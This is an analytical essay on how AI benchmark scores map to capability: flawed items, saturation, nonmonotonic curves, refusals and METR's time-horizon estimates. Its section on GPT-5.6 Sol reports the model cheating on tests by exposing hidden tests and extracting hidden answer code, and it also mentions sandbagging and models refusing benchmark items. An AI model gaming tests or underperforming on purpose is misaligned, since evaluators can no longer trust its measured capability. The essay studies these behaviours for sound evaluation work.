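In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June and dealt with errors in 42% of them:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
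|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The errors affected 43% of Tiers 1–3, coincidentally the same as the share of private problems that no model had solved in October. The two groups may not contain the same problems, and some problems may have been solvable despite their errors. Still, errors in the benchmark probably caused part of the apparent limit. A smaller correction in January had already covered a public problem with a mistake in its statement. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

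Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to pass, the maximum score would have been 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro would then have achieved about three-fifths of the maximum, and no model could have scored the 95% that Ihle and Bynke imagined.

The June correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements. Faulty items tend to lower all the models' scores together, so they distort a ranking less than an estimate of capability, which depends on the distances between models. Zhu found the same pattern after removing six benchmarks with signs of possible contamination. The models' ranking hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the contribution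 of rising capability to the price trend fell by about half under two of the three ways Zhu handled measurement error.

An evaluator could estimate u along with the curve's other parameters, but this requires models strong enough to have reached the plateau. Even then, a plateau at 80% looks the same whether the remaining items are broken or extremely hard, so someone has to check the items.

### How common is saturation?

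Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close together to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. In practice they couldn't separate the two cases well, because they rarely had independent evidence of where the ceiling was and used the best score so far instead.

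One saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 text-based benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

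The count of 29 depends heavily on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who replaced the number of items in the standard error with its square root. They did this to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, since sizes range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. A benchmark with 400 items is therefore treated as if it had 20. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth-best scores 91%, the index is 0.78, which indicates high saturation. With all 400 items in the formula, the index would be below 0.01, in the lowest of their five categories. When they used the full number of items for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. "Nearly half" is therefore a loose estimate of how many benchmarks are saturated, but the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

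Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to conclude much. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than open-ended ones.

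Akhtar and colleagues also found documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. These 40 were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were also 21 months older on average, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the problems contributed to saturation.

### The floor, and plateaus in the middle

The same mathematics applies at the bottom of the curve. A model that solves none of 43 items has a true success rate below about 8%, but the score sets no lower limit on its capability. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a score of zero seldom means that a model is completely incapable. Several generations of models can score 0% on a very hard benchmark while their ability rises towards the range it measures, so an evaluator who looks only at that benchmark will not see the progress until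 it is well under way.

Guessing makes capability estimates less precise near the floor of a benchmark than near the ceiling. On four-option questions the curve levels off at 25%, where the noise in the score is still close to its maximum. With 200 items and a slope of 2, a model that knows 5% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of about 29%, and the standard error of its capability level is 0.45. The error was 0.16 at the mirror-image position near the top of a benchmark without guessing, where the score is 95%. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a variant of Epoch's scale, fixes each benchmark's guessing floor in advance. This avoids mistaking lucky guesses for ability but doesn't make the curve steeper near the floor.

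A plateau can also occur in the middle of the curve if a benchmark has easy items and hard items with few in between. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of 1 and the other half a difficulty of 5, all with a slope of 2. A model at level 2.5 solves nearly all the easy items and almost none of the hard ones, so its expected score is 48%, compared with 52% for a model at level 3.5. A single logistic curve fitted to the whole benchmark would be steepest around 50%, so an evaluator using it would report the most precision where scores change little with capability.

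## Can one score point to two different capability levels?

One score fits a wide range of neighbouring capability levels where the curve is flat. If the curve is nonmonotonic, meaning that it dips somewhere as capability rises, one score can fit two far-apart levels but fit the levels between them badly. Such a curve has no single inverse, so no formula can convert every score on it into a unique level.

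Take an invented benchmark on which the expected score rises by 10 percentage points per level, from 40% at level 2 to 60% at level 4. At level 4 it drops to 50%, because models that capable begin to refuse some of the items, and then it climbs by 10 points per level again. A new model scores 55%, with a standard error of 2 points. Solving for the level on each rising stretch gives two answers:

- below level 4: 40 + 10(C − 2) = 55, so C = 3.5
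- from level 4 upwards: 50 + 10(C − 4) = 55, so C = 4.5

Bayes' rule copes with this because it never inverts the curve. It needs only the chance of seeing a score of 55% at each level:

| Capability level | Expected score | Distance from 55%, in standard errors | Chance of the observed score, relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 3.5 | 55% | 0 | 100% |
| Just below 4 | 60% | 2.5 | 4% |
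| 4.0 | 50% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 4.5 | 55% | 0 | 100% |
| 5.0 | 60% | 2.5 | 4% |

If all levels were equally likely beforehand, the posterior distribution has two equally high peaks, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2 levels. The distribution's average is 4.0, a level that fits the score badly. A 95% range that reflects both peaks has two parts, roughly 3.1 to 3.9 and 4.1 to 4.9.

If a capability threshold sits at level 4, between the peaks, the evaluator who gave the model a 50% chance of being above it before the test should still give it 50% afterwards. A colleague who started at 10% would also finish at 10%, as long as he treated the levels within each side of the threshold as equally likely. The score is good evidence against levels 2 and 6, but it doesn't help determine whether the model is above the threshold, which is the question that matters for safeguards. More test items wouldn't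 help either, because reducing the standard error from 2 points to 0.5 would make each peak a quarter as wide but still leave two peaks.

Only some scores have this problem. In the next table, all levels between 2 and 6 start with equal probability, and the standard error is still 2 points.

| Observed score | Best-fitting levels | Probability of being above level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.5 | 0.6% |
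| 50% | 3.0 or 4.0 | 33% |
| 55% | 3.5 or 4.5 | 50% |
| 60% | just below 4, or 5.0 | 67% |
| 65% | 5.5 | 99.4% |

An evaluator who doesn't know about the drop will probably fit a curve that only rises. If she has calibrated the benchmark on models spread evenly between levels 2 and 6, the best-fitting straight line rises 6.25 points per level and reaches 55% at level 4.0. She would report a capability level of 4.0 with a standard error of 0.32. This would look like an ordinary result, but the model is probably about half a level higher or lower.

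### How archaeologists handle it

Radiocarbon laboratories routinely deal with curves like this. A living plant takes in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate. The amount left in a dead plant gives its age in radiocarbon years, assuming that the air always contained the same proportion of carbon-14 as it did in 1950. Because that proportion has risen and fallen, laboratories convert radiocarbon years into calendar years with a calibration curve, which they build from samples of known age, such as tree rings. Hans Suess published the first one in 1967, with small wiggles that he drew freehand. The wiggles are real, although this was unclear for some time, and because of them one radiocarbon age can match several calendar dates.

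On one version of the calibration curve, a radiocarbon age of 1270 ± 10 years "before present" (counted back from 1950) converts to a probability distribution with three peaks, near AD 710, 740 and 760. Laboratories report results like this as separate date ranges, each with a probability. Before personal computers were common, they read the date range off the graph, from the points where the ends of the radiocarbon range met the curve. They now calculate the whole probability distribution, since some dates within the range are more likely than others.

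The radiocarbon curve has plateaus too. On the best known, the Hallstatt plateau, a radiocarbon age of about 2450 years before present converts to a calendar date somewhere between about 800 and 400 BC, however precise the measurement.

Laboratories can often resolve this ambiguity by dating a series of samples instead of one. If a piece of timber has enough rings, a laboratory can date several of them and count the rings in between to find how many years separate them. Each result is ambiguous by itself, but the series forms a pattern of ups and downs that usually matches only one stretch of the calibration curve. Researchers used this technique, called wiggle matching, to date a layer of volcanic ash in New Zealand to AD 1314, give or take 12 years.

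The same method would work on the invented benchmark if the developer knew that a second model was exactly one level stronger, but nobody can count the levels between two AI models the way a botanist counts rings. If the developer did know this and the second model also scored 55%, the first would be at level 3.5 and the second at 4.5. If the second scored 65%, the first would be at 4.5.

The comparison with radiocarbon dating has a more serious flaw, which is that evaluators have no independent knowledge of their curve. Radiocarbon laboratories know theirs independently of the samples they want to date, because someone has counted the tree rings, but evaluators have only the models' scores. When a new model scores lower than its predecessor, they can't tell from the score alone whether the curve has dipped or the new model is worse.

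The radiocarbon curve is also the same for every sample from the same environment, with separate published curves for the southern hemisphere and the oceans. On a benchmark, a dip caused by refusals might affect only one company's models, and it can even depend on the agent software. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time on one benchmark when it ran in a program called Pi, and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's own program, Claude Code. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, had mostly shown the opposite pattern, refusing more often in Claude Code. An evaluator would need a separate curve for each combination of model and software, and would have very few data points for any of them.

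### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

In the early 2020s, researchers found tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern they called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to collect such tasks. The contest attracted 99 entries, 11 of which won prizes, and people found nearly all of the winning tasks easy.

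One winning task in the Inverse Scaling Prize added the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of what?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The smallest models scored about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Larger models could follow the format and link beagles with dogs, but they missed the "not" and scored below 50%. McKenzie and colleagues call the question without the "not" a distractor task. They reasoned that a still more capable model would account for the "not", so accuracy would start at 50%, fall, and rise again. On this U-shaped curve, a score of 50% could come from a model too weak to understand the question or from a much stronger one that still misses the "not" half the time.

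Larger models did produce some U-shapes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 prize tasks. The largest PaLM had used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. Six tasks became U-shaped, four kept getting worse with size, and one improved steadily. With a single solved example in the prompt, those four became U-shaped or flat. Wei and colleagues also favoured the distractor explanation, though they called it speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

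OpenAI's GPT-4 had mixed results on the few tasks where McKenzie and colleagues had its scores. One task asked whether a bet had been sensible, after a series of examples in which the sensible bets had always won. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. On another task, which asked for a famous phrase with a changed ending, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

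In the prize task closest to the invented benchmark, models had to copy or capitalise sentences and ignore the commands that some of them contained. Performance improved with training compute up to a point, then got worse as larger models began to obey the commands. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling. An evaluator who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the improvement to continue.

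All of those models are now very old. Some indirect evidence suggests that newer ones handle the prize tasks better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks, varying how long the models reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, but it fell on new tasks designed for the experiment. The experiment compared short and long reasoning by the same model, so it can't show how accuracy differs between a weaker model and a stronger one.

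Inverse scaling has also appeared on benchmarks that weren't designed to produce it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 7.7% of benchmark problems and, after experiments that changed the prompts, attributed it to the prompting rather than to any limit on what the larger models could do. If that is right, a different prompt could remove the dip in the curve.

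In the largest recent study, *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 openly available models, from four families, that take images as well as text. Each model answered 29,386 questions. The researchers divided the benchmarks into subtasks, such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry, and compared every pair of models within a family. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more of them correctly. That happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The 375 cases came from 171 combinations of family and subtask, and in 87% of these, accuracy went both up and down as the models got larger.

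Some of this is noise. On a subtask with only 20 questions, chance can easily produce a lead of five questions, or 25 percentage points. Saxena and colleagues found that 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, before correcting for the number of comparisons. That is about 1.3% of all the comparisons they made, and chance alone could produce as many if the models in each pair were equally good. The overall count is therefore weak evidence. The 87% is weak evidence too, because a noisy line through several models will usually go up and down a little.

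The biggest reversals are much harder to dismiss. On 150 jigsaw questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, and one with 30 billion scored 60%. The smaller model got 45 questions right that the larger one missed, and missed only nine that the larger one got right. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so calling it larger is debatable, but a 32-billion model that uses all its parameters at once scored just 62%. The two Molmo 2 models, from another family, showed a similar reversal on the same puzzles.

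Even a solid case of inverse scaling doesn't give an evaluator a calibration curve, because it relates scores to model size or training compute, while a calibration curve relates them to capability. If a larger model is worse at jigsaws because its training data contained fewer of them, its lower score correctly reflects its lower ability at jigsaws. The conversion goes wrong only when someone treats the jigsaw score as a measure of general ability.

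Reversals were much less common on whole benchmarks than on their parts. Saxena and colleagues found that the largest model in each family usually had the highest accuracy or came close to it, with a few clear exceptions. On BLINK, the visual benchmark that includes the jigsaws, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 30-billion-parameter one by 66.4% to 62.4%. Averaging over many kinds of question hides most reversals, so narrow tests, including most tests for particular dangerous skills, are more likely than broad ones to have nonmonotonic curves.

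### Refusals

Refusals can lower a model's score because the model is more capable. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it worried that the model's biology abilities could be used for harm as well as good. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, screen what users send and block whole categories of questions. A weaker model would have needed less protection and would have answered more of the questions.

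A model's score can depend heavily on how the evaluator handles refusals. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the independent evaluator Vals AI, describes passing each question that Fable 5 refused to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. With this method, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, was 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The difference is about 75 questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

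For comparison, the ten best models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* ranking of September 2026 all score between 93% and 96%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, as in the earlier examples, the fall from 93.18% to 55.56% would lower the estimated capability level by 1.2 units. Nobody familiar with Fable 5 would believe the lower estimate, but an evaluator who had only the percentage couldn't tell whether it came from a mediocre model that tried every question or a very good one that refused a large part of the test.

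Counting refusals as failures hardly changed broad averages. According to the same article, it reduced Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several benchmarks, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the same contrast for the next version. Its score on a benchmark called SRE Bench fell from 22.90% to 10.69% when tasks that had needed help from another model, 195 out of 262, counted as failures. Its Vals Index score fell by only about one point.

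Unlike the dips in inverse scaling, refusals are usually easy to spot, so an evaluator can count them separately and find out which explanation is right. On the invented benchmark, a model at level 3.5 would refuse nothing and one at level 4.5 would refuse several items, so reading the answers would rule out one of the peaks. But sometimes the answers aren't enough. When Fable 5 ran in Claude Code, the program recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

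Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. Counting them as failures is right for measuring what the public can do with the product, but wrong for estimating what the model could do if someone removed or evaded the safeguards. If another model answers the refused questions, the score measures a mixture of the two models. Dropping the refused items measures one model, but the remaining items may be easier or harder than the full set. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, dealt with this by comparing models on the same tasks. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the whole test. On the tasks it completed without help, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8.

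A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would bend a curve in the same way but leave no visible refusals. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no instances of sandbagging.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

One recent evaluation produced several capability estimates so far apart that they could be mistaken for the peaks of a nonmonotonic curve. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the secret tests, and in another, the model extracted hidden source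 code that contained the expected answer.

The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the first estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of the second estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time human work, and the third estimate is nearly seven weeks.

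None of the three scoring rules is clearly correct. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which were the most informative for a model this strong. METR said it did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

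This disagreement is about what counts as a success. METR had three different sets of marks for the same attempts, and each set led to one estimate. The cause was not a nonmonotonic curve, on which evaluators agree about the score but the score fits two levels. The disagreement is so large because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The estimate therefore lies where the curve is nearly flat, and a handful of changed marks can move it a long way.

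The remedy depends on the cause. METR could settle most of the dispute by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, but more careful marking would not remove a second peak that came from the curve. In the meantime, METR relied on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which made a sudden leap unlikely. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. An evaluator with two peaks could similarly use her prior to decide which one to believe.

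### Has anyone found two peaks?

No published AI evaluation appears to report a bimodal capability estimate, in which one score, marked by one agreed method, gives a posterior distribution with two separate peaks. The closest result comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), in which models of the same size were trained several times on synthetic tasks. The outcomes could fall into two groups, with some runs learning the task and others failing. On one task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as models got larger, entirely because a smaller share of runs succeeded. The average among successful runs never fell. These results show variation between models whose individual accuracy is known, whereas a bimodal estimate would express uncertainty about a single model.

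The lack of published examples is only weak evidence that the problem is rare, because the usual methods, including the one Ho and colleagues use, allow only rising curves and so could not reveal an example. If a stronger model scores lower because it refuses items, the lower score will look like lower capability or noise under these methods. To find a second peak, evaluators would have to allow the curve to fall, and they would need models on both sides of the dip whose capabilities they had established in some other way.

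## How does METR turn pass rates into a time horizon, and how firm is the result?

METR measures tasks in human working time, a unit that people can picture. It pays skilled professionals to do timed software tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

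Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they would take a professional who is new to the project, such as a freelancer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, someone who already knew the project would probably need less time. The horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would.

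### From attempts to a curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. They belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks in each.

METR first estimates how long each task takes people. Typically about four people attempt a task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 2 hours and 8 hours is 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8.) For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of the data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026).

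Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, p is the model's chance of passing, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. This is the usual calibration curve, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it separately for each model.

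METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in that task's family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but not for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve.

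Even so, the intervals are wide. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers at METR said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### The 80% horizon and the leverage of a shallow slope

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The odds of passing, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. Solving for t gives

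t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

At a success rate of 80%, (1 − p)/p is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of 0.6. By symmetry, its 20% horizon would be about 120 hours, although no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. All three horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so they aren't independent measurements. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

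Because the slope is so shallow, small differences in the success rate change the horizon a lot. Near the 50% point, doubling a task's length lowers the model's success rate by only about ten percentage points. If the model passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its horizon would therefore be nearly 24 hours. With a slope of 1.2, the same ten-point increase would raise the horizon only to about 17 hours.

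The suite has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so ten percentage points in the pass rate on them is about three tasks. If the tasks are independent, a 50% pass rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the horizon depended on these tasks alone, chance in which tasks were chosen could nearly double or halve it.

The slope is also uncertain. Suppose the results on short and medium tasks fix a model's 80% horizon at 70 minutes. A slope of 0.6 then gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and a slope of 0.7 gives 8.5 hours. The two curves predict pass rates of 36% and 29% on 30-hour tasks, and their predictions are closer on all shorter tasks. An evaluator would need many long tasks to tell the curves apart.

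Time horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. The formula's estimate of 20 seconds for Opus 4.6's 99% horizon is meaningless in practice. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

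### How the choice of curve changes the estimate for Opus 4.6

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to β² when fitting h and β to the results. This technique, called regularization, keeps a fit from taking extreme values when data are scarce. Here it pulled every slope towards zero without a good reason, so all the curves were slightly too shallow.

For a strong model, most of the tasks are shorter than its horizon, and it usually passes them. A shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. Weak models' horizons came out too short. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

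METR then published a reanalysis that tested how much the corrected figures depended on other choices. It found that the 12-hour figure depended heavily on failures on very easy tasks. This kind of fit penalizes a failure by −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of passing. The penalty is 0.7 when p is 50% and 6.9 when p is 99.9%. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

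To see the size of the effect, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes and fitted the curve again. The slope rose from 0.6 to roughly 1 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. The effect was large only for Opus 4.6, probably because its horizon was closest to the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

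METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. One gave all models the same slope. Another multiplied every predicted pass rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task had a 1 in 200 chance of failure. A third used a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of survival times and treats a failure like a death partway through the task. Some minimised the squared error, which limits how much any one failure can affect the fit. The simplest averaged the pass rates on tasks within a factor of two in length.

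For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a 50% horizon up to 35% shorter than METR's method did, and a longer 80% horizon.

METR checked how well each of these methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, calculated from the percentages METR published. Nguyen and Fithian later found that the shared slope beat METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. A separate slope for each model seems to capture mostly noise, which is a good reason to prefer the 8-hour estimate to the 12-hour one.

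### How the choice of tasks changes it

The choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, so models could have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but it cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from the five public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had pass rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on the four it did not fully solve. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the other 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of these tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at in general. The 12-hour result may therefore be genuine,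 but it depends heavily on METR having included a handful of tasks that suit this model.

METR had already seen how much the choice of tasks matters when it moved from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1. It went from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it also revised 53. These estimates date from before the regularization fix:

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
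|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals. METR changed its agent software at the same time but attributes only a small share of the differences to that change. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164.

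The revision increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

### Errors in the human times

METR's method bases task difficulty on human completion times, whereas an ordinary benchmark bases it on the models' own results. Errors in the human times therefore affect the horizon. METR estimated the size of these errors from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks that had both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. When four successful attempts are averaged, 80% of the results should be within a factor of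 about 1.7.

When task times are noisy, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because some of them belong to shorter tasks. A model that passes a 5-hour task recorded as 15 hours gets credit for a 15-hour task, which lengthens its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more sensitive to underestimated times. If a 4-hour task is recorded as 30 minutes, the model's failure on it looks like unreliability on short tasks.

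METR's first check was to cap all human times at 8 hours. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and some remained above 8 hours. A few tasks with wildly overestimated human times therefore can't explain the long horizons.

The second check was a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. METR multiplied the recorded times by random factors of the same typical size as the errors already present. It made 200 such datasets at each of several noise levels, fitted the curve to all of them, and drew a trend through the results:

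horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(kλ)

λ is the amount of added noise, where 1 means as much again as the data already contained. The observed data are at λ = 0. Following the trend back to λ = −1 gives an estimate of what the horizon would be with no noise at all, which is the observed horizon times e^(−k).

For Opus 4.6 this came to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. METR repeated the calculation with other curves and with the private tasks alone. In the table, the uncorrected figures for the last three curves come from working back from METR's percentages:

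| Curve | All tasks, uncorrected | All tasks, corrected | Private tasks only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's own) | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| The same with a 0.995 ceiling | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 h | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

With all the tasks included, the four methods differ by up to four hours before the correction and by about one hour after it. The shared-slope estimate changes least, because errors in the human times can't make one model's curve shallower without affecting all the others. As a single figure for Opus 4.6 on this suite, 7 or 8 hours is probably a better choice than 12.

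That agreement is only limited evidence that the corrected figures are right, because they all rely on the same extrapolation. When METR added one more round of noise for Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%, depending on the random factors. METR could not rule out that the true horizon was up to 60% lower than estimated. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction to the 50% horizon was small.

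All these figures lie within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours, though the lowest is only just inside it. Nearly all the corrections lower the estimate, while most of the interval is above 12 hours. The interval is still useful for judging how far a different set of tasks might move the estimate, but it isn't centred on the most likely value.

### Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

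Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model passed every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated attempts therefore add less information than you would expect from their number. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures if the attempts were independent and the fitted curve gave the right chance of passing each task. The actual share was 83%.

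METR's curve does not account for such differences between tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian fitted an IRT model that does. Each task has its own difficulty θ, and an AI model with ability α passes it with probability σ(α − βθ). The human time predicts θ only approximately, with one random deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. To find the pass rate for a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties that tasks of that length might have.

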